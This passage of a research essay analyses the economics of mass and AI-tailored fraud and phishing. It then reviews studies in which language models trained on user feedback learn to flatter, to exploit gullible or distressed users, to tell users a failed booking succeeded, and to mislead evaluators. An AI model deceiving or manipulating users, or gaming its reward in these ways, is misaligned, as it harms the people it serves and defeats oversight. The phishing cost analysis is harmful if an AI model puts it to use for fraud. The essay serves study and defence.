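|---|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone | 0.1% | $0.001 | $49,900 |
| Tailored by hand | 0.2% | $4.001 | −$300,100 |
| Tailored by AI | 0.2% | $0.031 | $96,900 |

Victims respond identically to tailoring by hand and by AI, but only tailoring by AI makes money. It pays when each victim is worth more than $30, while tailoring by hand would pay only if each were worth more than $4,000.

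As with the tailoring gain, p should be the success rate of the best single message the attacker could have sent.

### Why so much fraud is mass-produced

In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley (2010) distinguishes attacks that need work on each target from attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of targets. Phishing emails try to trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password, and sending ten million of them costs little more than sending five million, according to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

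One spam campaign in Herley's paper sent 350 million emails and earned $2,800. If the campaign broke even, each email cost less than a thousandth of a cent. An attacker who spent an hour on each target at the minimum wage could reach only 386 people for the same $2,800.

Better success rates can't make up for such a difference in reach. Herley cites a study in which generic phishing emails fooled 16% of recipients and targeted ones fooled 72%, or 4.5 times as many. For the spam campaign, that improvement would be worth two or three thousandths of a cent per email. AI tailoring at 3 cents per email would cost about a thousand times that, so even cheap AI doesn't make tailoring worthwhile for the least profitable spam.

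An attacker who works on each target therefore needs richer victims. If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, and a targeted attacker's victims are each worth 1,000 times as much, the targeted attacker still has to succeed ten times as often to earn the same. She also has to see who is worth attacking, so Herley concludes that such attacks need wealth to be both concentrated and visible. *Spear phishing* (2014) cites an old estimate from the technology company Cisco that fits this account. Tailored attacks earned more than ten times as much as mass attacks from a quarter as many victims, or over 40 times as much per victim.

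The rarity of tailored fraud is therefore weak evidence about human judgment. Even if everyone had a weakness that only a personal message could exploit, most people would still receive mass mailings as long as finding each weakness took an hour. Attackers may use generic messages even when they are well placed to tailor them. *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024) describes a search of 113 million emails sent by employees of 92 organizations for phishing from colleagues' hijacked accounts. Most of the attackers used generic content.

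### A message that selects its victims

A fraudster can also save money by finding a cheap way to pick out promising victims. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Herley asks why fraudsters tell a story that so many people recognize as a scam. On a website that collects such emails, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the promised money and another 34% named other West African countries.

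Herley's answer is that the email costs almost nothing, while the conversation after a reply takes a lot of work. Someone who writes back for a week and then becomes suspicious takes up the fraudster's time and pays him nothing. An outlandish story puts such people off at the start. In the following example, each victim pays $2,000 and the emails are free.

| Story | Replies | Victims | Profit at $30 per conversation | Profit at $0.50 per conversation |
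|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | 10,000 | 100 | −$100,000 | $195,000 |
| Outlandish | 500 | 50 | $85,000 | $99,750 |

At $30 per conversation, the outlandish story is more profitable although it finds only half as many victims.

Every recipient gets the same Nigerian email, but it isn't a universal exploit because almost nobody falls for it. It isn't personalized either. Recipients select themselves by deciding whether to reply, so the fraudster needs no data about them. Herley supports this explanation with a mathematical model and the count of emails, but doesn't test different stories. Fraudsters who copied one another's emails would produce the same pattern.

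### When AI holds the conversation

Cheap conversation undermines the case for an outlandish story. In Herley's model, approaching everyone is profitable when

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of people who would eventually pay, G is the net gain from one of them, and C is the cost of an attempt. If attempts cost nothing, the condition holds whenever there are any victims at all, and Herley notes that there is then little point in restraint. In the example above, the plausible story becomes more profitable once a conversation costs less than about $10.50. An AI that could hold the whole conversation for less than that would give fraudsters a reason to write more believable first messages.

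The argument would still apply to any step that takes a lot of work even with AI. Fraudsters have to collect the money and move it, which Herley says often takes work for each victim. Each skeptic who joins a conversation may also report it. Fraudsters would then still want to deter skeptics, but later in the conversation, before the laborious steps.

Cheap attempts also weaken the protection people get from being different from one another. Herley considers a fraudster who ranks people by how promising they look and approaches only those worth the cost. In one example, 1% of the population would fall for a particular fraud, and a successful attempt gains nine times what a failed one costs. Because the fraudster's ranking is good but imperfect, he can profitably approach only 34% of the vulnerable people. If the same people were instead split evenly among 20 different frauds, that share would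 fall to 2%, because each fraud would have so few potential victims that looking for them would be barely profitable.

So if exploits have to be personal, many vulnerable people escape because finding them costs too much. But the fraudster's cutoff depends on the cost of an attempt relative to the gain and to the number of potential victims. If AI made attempts 20 times cheaper, that would cancel the effect of splitting the victims among 20 frauds and return the share approached to about 34%. The fraudster would still have to invent 20 frauds, but AI might make that cheaper too.

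### Trials of tailored phishing

Phishing tailored to one recipient is called spear phishing. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 101 people recruited mainly around universities. A language model searched for public information about each person and wrote an email. Of those who received these emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails written by human experts. The share was 56% when a human checked and sometimes corrected the AI's work, and 12% for an adapted spam email.

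The experts wrote a single invitation to join a research project and sent it to everyone in their group of 25. It suited university students and researchers in general, and it worked as well as the emails that AI had tailored to individuals. The groups were so small that the true difference could be almost 30 percentage points in either direction. Still, personalization can't explain the gap between 12% and 54%, since one well-chosen message produced it too.

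Counting the work on a shared email only once also shrinks AI's estimated profit advantage. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), reports that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. In the 2024 calculation, which assumes Russian wages and a typical rate of turning clicks into money, the expert email loses $2 per hour of work, while the AI emails earn $95. But this calculation counts 30 minutes of work for each recipient of the expert email, although all 25 received the same one. Dividing the half hour among them gives a profit of about $81 an hour. Heiding and colleagues expect a shared email to do worse in larger and more varied groups, which is plausible but untested.

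*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial on 7,741 employees of a German university, run as part of its regular security training. For about half of them, a search for their email address could find public information online. The researchers randomly assigned these people to receive a generic email, one tailored by AI, or one that a security researcher tailored by hand in seven minutes. The rest could receive only generic emails. The table gives clicks as a share of delivered emails.

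| Email | Recipients | Clicked | Cost of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | People without public information | 3.6% | None |
| Generic | People with public information | 5.9% | None |
| Tailored by AI | People with public information | 10.4% | $0.03 |
| Tailored by hand | People with public information | 24.2% | 7 minutes |

Among people with public information about them, AI tailoring raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 (95% interval roughly 1.3 to 2.5). Czybik and colleagues conclude that it almost tripled the rate, but they compare the tailored emails with all the generic ones, most of which went to people without public information, who clicked less.

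Even this smaller gain may not all come from tailoring. The generic emails asked people to reset a password or fill in a survey, while the tailored ones were mostly about things like conferences and collaborations. One good conference invitation sent to everyone might have done as well, as the shared research invitation did in the earlier trial. The hand-tailored emails used the same sources of information as the AI and did more than twice as well, but one expert wrote them all, and they may have been better emails regardless of the tailoring. Sending some of them to the wrong people, as Caffier and colleagues did with donation appeals, would have shown how much the match between email and recipient mattered.

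More data didn't make the AI's emails more effective. They got clicks from 12.7% of people with the shortest profiles, 12.1% of the middle group, and only 6.3% of those with the longest profiles. Generic emails got clicks from 5.5% of that last group, so tailoring added less than one percentage point there. Czybik and colleagues found that the AI paraphrased long profiles more and used fewer of their details. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected 1,436 evaluations of AI-written phishing messages with four levels of personalization. The most personalized messages scored 7.6 points higher out of 100 for convincingness than the least personalized. The two results are compatible if effectiveness depends on how much personal detail the message contains, though survey ratings are weaker evidence than clicks.

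These trials provide realistic values for the cost model. Heiding and colleagues estimate that a successful phishing attack earns $136 and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to a successful attack. They took those percentages from ordinary online marketing, so the results are rough. The table combines these estimates with the German click rates.

| Clicks that lead to a payoff | Value of a click | Gain per email from AI tailoring | Gain per email from hand tailoring |
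|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | $0.82 | $0.04 | $0.15 |
| 2.35% | $3.20 | $0.15 | $0.59 |
| 7.9% | $10.74 | $0.49 | $1.98 |

At 3 cents per email, AI tailoring is profitable in every row, though barely in the first. Seven minutes of work costs 64 cents at the average Russian wage and about $4 at the American one, so tailoring by hand is profitable only in the last row at the Russian wage. A human writer is a better investment than the AI when a click is worth more than about $4 at Russian wages or $29 at American ones. The German trial used small open models that can run on one graphics card, so current frontier models could well narrow the gap with human writers.

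AI tailoring also has a fixed cost. Heiding and colleagues put the development of their system at 260 hours, or about $16,000, and calculate that an attacker would have to email about 10,000 people to recover that cost at the middle rate. AI tailoring is therefore also a form of mass production, because the same system produces every personalized email.

### Advertising platforms as matchmakers

*How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written advertisements on Meta's platforms in Britain. The advertisements promoted a newspaper's travel article to women, men, people aged 18 to 24, and people over 55. For each group, the researchers compared a general-audience advertisement with three tailored versions, which changed the tone, added themes the group might like, or emphasized suitable parts of the article.

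Tailoring did not consistently raise engagement (likes, comments, shares and saves), and changing the tone significantly lowered it among older people. Each version reached only about 500 to 800 people, so the tests could easily have missed a difference of 5 percentage points from a typical engagement rate of 22%.

El Fraihi and colleagues also report that tailored advertisements were generally cheaper per engagement:

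| Audience | General version | Changed tone | Added themes | Changed emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | €0.14 | €0.12 | €0.12 | €0.12 |
| Men | €0.12 | €0.14 | €0.11 | €0.12 |
| Aged 18–24 | €0.13 | €0.10 | €0.13 | €0.13 |
| Over 55 | €0.15 | €0.16 | €0.14 | €0.16 |

Averaged over all the groups, the tailored versions were only about 4% cheaper than the general version, and three of the twelve were more expensive. The cheapest tailored version in every group did cost less than the general one, but the best of three versions will often beat a single alternative by luck.

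As with the personality-matched advertisements on Facebook, the prices also reflect which people Meta's system selected to see each version, even within a test. El Fraihi and colleagues measured this selection by running advertisements without choosing an audience. A version without text went to an audience that was 63% male, while one with a tone meant for women went to an audience that was 54% male. Matching could also backfire, as the share of viewers over 55 fell from 14% to 8% when advertisements used a tone meant for older people.

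A dishonest advertiser could benefit from this system without knowing anyone's weaknesses. He could pay for responses to one misleading advertisement and let the platform look for people likely to respond. Recipients of the Nigerian email select themselves, whereas here the platform selects them. The platform spreads the cost of collecting data over all its advertisers, so targeting can be cheap even where personalization is not.

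### The price of attention

Getting a message to people can cost much more than writing it. Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, describes two experiments by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that compared political chatbots with videos of human advocates. For the first, on immigration policy, the researchers recruited 5,150 people. The chatbots and the videos were about equally persuasive, both immediately and five weeks later. In the second experiment, on three other policies, the videos were at most slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimated from simulations that chatbots cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

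The estimate doesn't measure the value of tailoring, because a chatbot differs from a video in many other ways and voters can be persuaded without being misled. Chen and colleagues also found that traditional methods currently scale better, because it is hard to get many voters to talk to a political chatbot.

When attention is expensive, even small gains from tailoring are worthwhile. The cost per persuaded person is c/p, where c is the cost of approaching someone and p is the chance of persuading them, so tailoring that raises p by 5% is worthwhile if it adds less than 5% to c. Personal data improved persuasion by about that much in the British chatbot experiments. If getting someone into a conversation costs $2, a 5% improvement justifies spending up to 10 cents on tailoring, and AI tailoring may cost only 3 cents. Campaigns and fraudsters may therefore start tailoring almost everything,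 even if it makes little difference to the people they approach. Widespread tailoring would then be no better evidence that people have strong personal weaknesses than its earlier rarity was that they lack them.

### What reported fraud leaves out

Available fraud figures don't show what share of losses comes from tailored schemes. Heiding and colleagues cite the FBI's complaint center, which received about 115,000 reports of phishing in 2019 and 300,000 in 2023. These are counts of reports, not losses, and a report may concern a mass mailing or a message written for one person. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by Barracuda Networks, a company that sells email security, that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If that is roughly right, tailored attacks do far more damage per email than mass attacks. But the estimate covers breaches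 rather than losses, and attackers may have reserved tailored emails for the organizations most worth breaching.

Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29, 2026, after a breach that began in June and spread through September and October, according to The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026). Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, a prize that size would justify spending up to $6.3 million on preparation. With that budget, attackers can afford to work for months on a few employees, and the cost of writing a message hardly matters.

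Yet the fake job interview at the start of the attack was a well-known technique. Like the fake kidnapping, it combined a standard method with details chosen for a particular victim. Deceiving people was only part of the attack. Betz (2026) reports in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* that the hackers also used one of the company's internal AI tools.

Reported cases are a biased sample of fraud. A theft of billions makes the news, but someone who loses $40 may tell nobody, and a victim who never notices the deception can't report it. Herley considers widely circulated estimates of victims and criminal earnings little better than speculation. Failed attempts are even less visible than small losses, so crime reports can't provide the success rate p in the cost model. A thousand reports of one scam could come from a message that fooled most of its recipients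 or from one that went to a hundred million people and fooled a thousand.

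## What AI learns when trained on feedback from different kinds of people

An AI system trained on human approval can find people's weaknesses without anyone deciding to look for them, whereas a fraudster has to decide whether a weakness is worth paying to find. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training procedure, called reinforcement learning. The developer gives the model a prompt, scores the responses it writes, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely, whether or not they scored well for a good reason. The scores may come directly from people, as when users click on a thumbs-up, or from a reward model, a second network that predicts how people would rate a response.

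If some people reward flattery or harmful advice and others don't, the model could learn to flatter everyone, which would be a universal exploit, or only the people who reward flattery, which would be a personalized one.

### Why it matters whether the model can tell people apart

Suppose that users rate replies from 0 to 10, and that some of them want to hear that they did nothing wrong.

| Reply | Rating by users who want validation | Rating by other users | Average if 25% want validation | Average if 10% want validation |
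|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses the user | 10 | 6 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Points out the mistake | 4 | 7 | 6.25 | 6.7 |

If 25% of users want validation, a model that can't tell users apart gets the highest average rating by endorsing everyone, even though the other 75% would rather hear the truth. If only 10% want validation, it does better by being candid with everyone. A model that can tell users apart endorses those who want validation and is candid with the rest. In the 25% case, this gets an average rating of 7.75, and the tailoring gain is the 0.75 points by which that exceeds the rating for endorsing everyone.

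Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that influences a rating but is not an input to the reward model "hidden context". When developers pool many raters' answers anonymously, each rater's identity is hidden context. Developers often ask raters which of two responses they prefer and train the reward model on these comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method then ranks responses by a voting rule called the Borda count:

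BC(a) = the probability that a rater prefers response a to another response, averaged over the other responses

This rule counts how often people prefer a response, but not how strongly. In their example, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes and don't want to read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for poorer students. If 20% of users would each gain 10 points from the information and the other 80% would each lose 1 point, mentioning the grants would gain users an average of 1.2 points. But most users would prefer responses without them, so the chatbot would learn to leave the grants out.

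The same rule would make the model in the table candid in both cases, because most users prefer candor. So when only two replies are possible, a minority with strong preferences can change what a model learns from scores but not what it learns from comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also studied hidden context in real human comparisons. In half of the data, raters had picked the more helpful response, and in the other half the less harmful one. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness data preferred the harmful answer for 52% of the jailbreaks, the one trained on the harmlessness data for 4%, and the one trained on both for 25%. The combined model had averaged the two standards without any information about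 which one a rater was using.

### Singling out 2% of users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct in several roles, including a therapy chatbot. Another language model played users who described problems such as smoking, gambling or theft and rated the replies. Most users rewarded sound advice, but a "gameable" minority rewarded encouragement. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to imitate the best-rated sixteenth of its conversations and avoid the worst-rated sixteenth.

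Even when only 2% of users were gameable, a chatbot trained on user feedback learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. One chatbot praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets.

The chatbot could recognize gameable users because each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with memory might keep. The notes described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. In follow-up experiments, half the users were gameable, and the researchers replaced these notes with other clues.

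| Difference between the two groups | Result |
|---|---|
| Obvious differences in the opening message | Harmful behavior emerged faster than with the notes |
| Subtle differences in the opening message | The chatbot struggled after one message but not after two |
| None in the opening message, only in later replies | Harmful conversations with 75% of gameable users and 20% of others |
| Favorite color in the notes (red or blue) | Harmful behavior emerged faster than with the notes on gullibility |

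The color experiment shows that a model can learn to target people without any information about why they are vulnerable. Williams and colleagues suspect that describing a user as gullible made the chatbot more careful at first, which slowed the training.

When gameable users are rare and the clues that identify them are weak, a model that tries to target them will mostly harm other users. If the rates of 75% and 20% still held when only 2% of users were gameable, about 93% of the harmful conversations would be with users who weren't gameable. Williams and colleagues expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users, since harmful replies to other users lower the model's reward.

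The researchers also found an exploit that needed no targeting. A booking assistant used a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the tool or its error messages. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began talking users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather. This exploit can be universal because every user lacks the same information.

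Targeted exploits are harder to detect. When 2% of users were gameable, the therapy chatbot scored the same on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) as before training. Those tests don't include the clues that trigger the harmful behavior.

### When the model can't see who wants validation

Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, studied the opposite case, in which the model isn't told what each user wants. They used an existing training environment for empathetic chatbots, where a language model plays 500 characters and reports how each one feels after the conversation, and the reported feeling is the reward. In the original mix, 24.6% of the characters privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with this share set to 0%, 12%, 24.6% or 50%.

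They tested the trained models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged half the posters to be at fault. Other language models labeled each of the trained models' replies as endorsing the poster, challenging the poster or neither. A reply counted as an endorsement only if it cleared the poster without naming any fault.

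Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters who were at fault. After training without validation-seekers, it endorsed 34% to 36%. With validation-seekers, the rate rose with each 10-point increase in their share, by 3.1 percentage points as measured by one judge model and 4.4 as measured by another. The rate rose even though the test posts did not ask for validation.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. Some test posts ended with a request to be told directly if the poster was in the wrong. Across the six models trained with 24.6% or 50% validation-seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by an average of 11 points with this request and 13 points without it. Even before training, the request lowered endorsement by only 4 points according to one judge and 1 point according to the other.

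### A lower bar, not worse discrimination

A model might endorse more people at fault because it has become worse at telling who is at fault, or because it now endorses people more readily. Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of blameless posters whom the model endorses and F the share of posters at fault whom it endorses. Then

discrimination d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

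Here z and d′ mean the same as in the headline tests, but for endorsements instead of beliefs. The criterion is the threshold for an endorsement, and a lower value means the model endorses everyone more readily.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that increasing the share of validation-seekers from 0% to 50% lowers the criterion by 0.46 and raises discrimination by 0.12. The table shows the result of applying these changes to the original model.

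| | Endorses blameless posters | Endorses posters at fault | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61% | 34% | 0.69 | 0.07 |
| After training with 50% validation-seekers | 79% | 50% | 0.81 | −0.39 |

So the model still distinguishes the two groups at least as well as before. If we count an endorsement as a verdict of "not at fault" and anything else as "at fault", the share of correct verdicts goes only from about 64% to 65%. But the errors shift from doubting blameless people to reassuring people who are at fault, which a developer who tracked only overall accuracy would miss.

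The rise in endorsement is about what theory predicts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze how optimizing for a reward changes the probability p that a model agrees with the user. For weak optimization of strength β,

change in p ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for not agreeing)

If validation-seekers give a bonus G for an endorsement and other users are indifferent, endorsing raises the average reward by G times the share of validation-seekers. A model that can't tell users apart should then endorse everyone more often, with the increase proportional to that share. The factor p(1 − p) also means that training hardly changes how often the model gives a reply it already gives almost always or almost never.

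Results vary too much between training runs to confirm that the effect is exactly proportional to the share of validation-seekers. For posters at fault who asked for honesty, endorsement rose by 13 and 6 points in two runs with 24.6% validation-seekers, and by 11 and 21 points in two runs with 50%.

Zhang and colleagues ruled out some other explanations. Among models that had moved equally far from the original model, those trained with more validation-seekers still endorsed more people. The result also held when the researchers replaced the characters' feelings with another model's rating of the whole conversation, which did not consider the users' goals. For posters at fault who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% and 0% validation-seekers was then 13 points instead of 17. But the rated conversations included the users' reactions, so the rating probably still reflected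 what they wanted.

### The same reward with the goals visible

The researchers then repeated the training at 24.6% but stated each user's goal, either in the model's instructions or in the user's first message. The model learned to target posters whose stated goal was validation, endorsing at least 96% of them whether or not they were at fault. When posters stated other goals, it endorsed those at fault 5 to 31 percentage points less often than the original model did, depending on the training run. When posters asked for honesty without stating a goal in the training format, endorsement rose by only about 3 points.

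This is the clearest evidence that the same reward can produce either kind of exploit. The characters, the share of validation-seekers and the source of the reward were the same, and the difference was whether the model could see who it was talking to. When it couldn't, it learned a universal exploit that also affected people who had asked for the truth, but when it could, it learned a personalized exploit that mainly affected people who wanted to hear that they were right.

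It is less clear how much information a model needs before it starts to target particular types of user. In a single run, Zhang and colleagues marked each type of user with a meaningless tag, and the model did not learn to target them. This seems to conflict with the result for favorite colors, but it is weak evidence that tags don't work, because the model settled into a different way of earning reward. When users had hidden goals, their opening messages were a poor guide to what they wanted. A classifier using those messages would be right 63% of the time on average across the types, compared with 50% for guessing.

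Training on feedback from paid annotators usually resembles the hidden case because the model knows nothing about them. Williams and colleagues point out that such a model can learn only tricks that work on average. Chatbots with a memory are closer to the visible case, as are proposals to learn each user's preferences separately instead of averaging them. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) makes such a proposal but concedes that a model with this knowledge could tailor persuasion to a person's biases and emotional vulnerabilities.

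### Using what customers disclose

Without special training, a model can also target people if its instructions give it a goal and the user reveals a weakness. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 existing models play customer assistants in 540 everyday decisions with two options each. They recorded which option a model recommended by default, then instructed it to steer customers toward the other. In one scenario, the assistant by default always recommended a $420 refund over a $150 voucher. When its instructions favored the voucher, it told a customer who was short of money to take the voucher because money was tight.

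The customers' messages came in pairs that differed in one sentence, such as whether money was tight or not an issue. Two language models labeled all 619,600 replies for whether they used that sentence to push the promoted option. The targeting effect compares how much the goal increased such exploitation in each half of a pair:

targeting effect = increase when the customer discloses a problem − increase when the customer says the opposite

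The table gives this effect in percentage points. In the last column, the instructions also promised the model points for success and told it to consider what the customer believes, wants and fears.

| Disclosed problem | Nine open models | Six closed models | Nine open models with points for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | 6.7 | 8.7 | 11.6 |
| Money trouble | 10.4 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| Little knowledge of the subject | −3.4 | −6.8 | −8.4 |
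| Nobody to ask for advice | 0.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Of the 15 models, 14 pushed the promoted option, and 12 used customers' distress or money trouble to do so. The effects were largest for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest Google model in the test, at 19 points for distress and 22 for money trouble. But targeting does not consistently increase as models improve. GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the promoted option in at most about 2% of replies. GPT-5.4 mini pushed it in 31%, but the goal raised exploitation less for customers with money trouble than for those without it. It advised one customer with money trouble against paying for the seat selection it was instructed to sell.

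The models used much the same tactics. They mostly promised relief to distressed customers and told customers with money trouble that the cost was a saving or an investment. As with the fake kidnapping, everyone in a given situation gets the same tactic.

Jiang and colleagues measured what the assistants wrote, not whether customers followed the advice. Such advice can work, however. In an experiment they cite by Sabour and colleagues, GPT-4o advisers with a hidden objective raised participants' odds of choosing the inferior option five- to eightfold.

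### Results with real people

Most of the users in these experiments were simulated, and the ones that reward flattery do so because the researchers wrote them to. The training experiments therefore show what a model learns from such users, but not how common such users are or whether real people would believe the resulting replies.

In one case involving real users, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 whose training had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward signals. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Users who had tried it before the release seemed to like it, so asking people whether they approved did not reveal the problem. OpenAI believes the clicks probably contributed, but it had changed several things at once. It describes a general shift toward pleasing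 users, as expected in the hidden case, and adds that memory made the effect worse in some cases. It does not report how the shift varied between users.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether tricks learned from one source of approval also work on people who took no part in the training. They trained two models to answer questions about long passages and argue for their answers, each with a different reward model. One reward model predicted the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and the other predicted the judgments of evaluators in an earlier study. They also trained a third model to write programs and rewarded it for passing two simple tests that imitated how people check code.

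The researchers then recruited 35 freelancers for the questions and 10 students for the programs. The freelancers could read the passage and had three minutes for each answer. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training | Evaluators who made more errors after training |
|---|---|---|---|
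| Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 76% |
| Evaluators in an earlier study | 41.0% | 65.1% | 71% |
| Two simple program tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 90% |

The answers barely became more accurate. The model instead became better at defending wrong ones, for example by inventing statistics or picking misleading quotations. Because these tricks misled new evaluators, they must have exploited something those evaluators shared with the source of the reward.

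The last column suggests that the tricks worked on most evaluators, though it doesn't measure how strongly they affected each one. Even if training affected everyone equally, some people would appear to improve by chance. The evaluators were also fairly alike, since the freelancers were all native English speakers with experience in reading and answering questions, and the students all knew how to program.

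Researchers dispute whether ordinary training would produce such a model. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable during training. The reward models did not receive the passages, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation.

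When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, training with the Chatbot Arena reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. This is good evidence that the original setup exaggerated how readily training teaches a model to mislead. The finding that the tricks transferred to new people still stands, because evaluators in the original study did accept more wrong answers. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so we don't know whether the wrong answers that remained after their corrections had also become more convincing.

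## Whether a diverse panel of raters protects against exploits

Developers can have several people with different backgrounds judge each output, to try to make it harder for a model to find tricks that mislead them. A trick then earns a high score only if it works on many of the raters.

How well a diverse panel protects against a trick depends on how many people the trick misleads. Suppose raters decide by majority vote whether an answer is correct, and a trick has the same chance of misleading each rater, independently of the others. The table shows how often a wrong answer passes.

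| Share of people the trick misleads | One rater | 11 raters | 101 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 25% | 2% |
| 60% | 60% | 75% | 98% |

Adding raters to a majority vote almost eliminates personalized exploits, which fool only a minority of raters, but makes universal exploits, which fool most raters, almost certain to succeed. According to *Can individual subjective confidence in training questions predict group performance*, majority votes on two options tend to help when people are right more than half the time on average and make different mistakes. The first condition fails for any output that contains a universal exploit, because most raters will judge it wrongly.

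### What averaging removes

When raters give scores instead of votes, a rater's error is the difference between the score and the output's true quality. Let s² be the variance of each rater's errors and r the correlation between the errors of any two raters. The average score of m raters then has the error variance

s² × (1 + (m − 1)r) / m

If each rater's error has variance s² and any two raters' errors have correlation r, the average error of ten raters has variance 0.10 s² when their errors are independent and 0.37 s² when r is 0.3. Adding raters cannot bring this variance below r × s², because averaging does not remove errors that all raters share. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) calls this limit a "sociological floor" and attributes it to the norms, media and ways of thinking that people from the same culture share.

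The formula also implies that a panel of m raters is equivalent to m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent raters. When r is 0.3, ten raters are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and adding more raters can't raise that number above about 3.3.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) derives a similar limit for AI models that answer yes-or-no questions together. By its formula, if one model is right 84% of the time, ten independent models together are right 99.9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.3 between models, ten are right 95% of the time, and an unlimited number only 97%.

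### What search does to the remaining errors

Training favors the outputs with the highest scores, so rating errors matter more than they would in a random sample. Suppose a system picks the highest-scored of 1,000 equally good outputs, and errors are normally distributed. The chosen output's higher score is then entirely due to error. The last column shows how much a new rater would overrate that output if the new rater's errors had the same correlation with everyone else's.

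| Raters | Overstatement by the panel's score | Overstatement by a new rater |
|---|---|---|
| One, r = 0.3 | 3.2 s | 1.0 s |
| Ten, r = 0 | 1.0 s | 0 |
| Ten, r = 0.3 | 2.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Unlimited, r = 0.3 | 1.8 s | 1.8 s |

Optimizing against a panel of raters pushes a system away from personalized exploits and toward universal ones. With one rater, the search mostly finds outputs that suit that person, and less than a third of the error carries over to someone else. Individual quirks largely cancel out across ten raters, so the highest scores go to outputs that everybody overrates. Going from one rater to ten reduces the total error from 3.2 s to 2.0 s but increases the part that new people share from 1.0 s to 1.6 s.

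The panel still helps when outputs differ in quality. If quality varies as much as one rater's errors do, a single rater's top-scored output is on average 2.3 s better than a typical one. With ten raters and r = 0.3, the advantage rises to 2.8 s, compared with 3.2 s for perfect judgment. A new rater would overrate the panel's choice by 0.8 s and the single rater's by 0.7 s, but this difference is small compared with the gain in quality.

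Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove limits on how much such a search can gain from errors. If the average score has error variance v and the system chooses among K outputs, the expected overstatement is at most √(2v log K), apart from any constant bias. The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the best output, is at most twice that. These limits grow slowly with K. For a single rater, searching a million outputs instead of 1,000 raises the overstatement from 3.2 s to 4.9 s.

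The proof assumes that very large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, which may not hold for exploits. Suppose one output in 500 contains a trick that raises every rater's score by 5 s, and the raters' other errors are independent. In a random sample of outputs, the correlation between raters would be only about 0.05, which looks harmless. But a search through 1,000 outputs has an 86% chance of including the trick, and if it does, averaging ten raters' scores makes an output with the trick almost certain to rank first. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, likewise warns that a class of mistakes can be too rare to affect ordinary tests of a judge and still dominate after optimization.

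### Why agreement between raters proves little

Afrin and Shihab also prove that a panel's own scores cannot reveal its shared errors. If every rater scores an output two points too high, the scores are the same as if the output were two points better and every rater had judged it correctly.

Measuring disagreement doesn't solve the problem. The expected variance of the scores within a panel is

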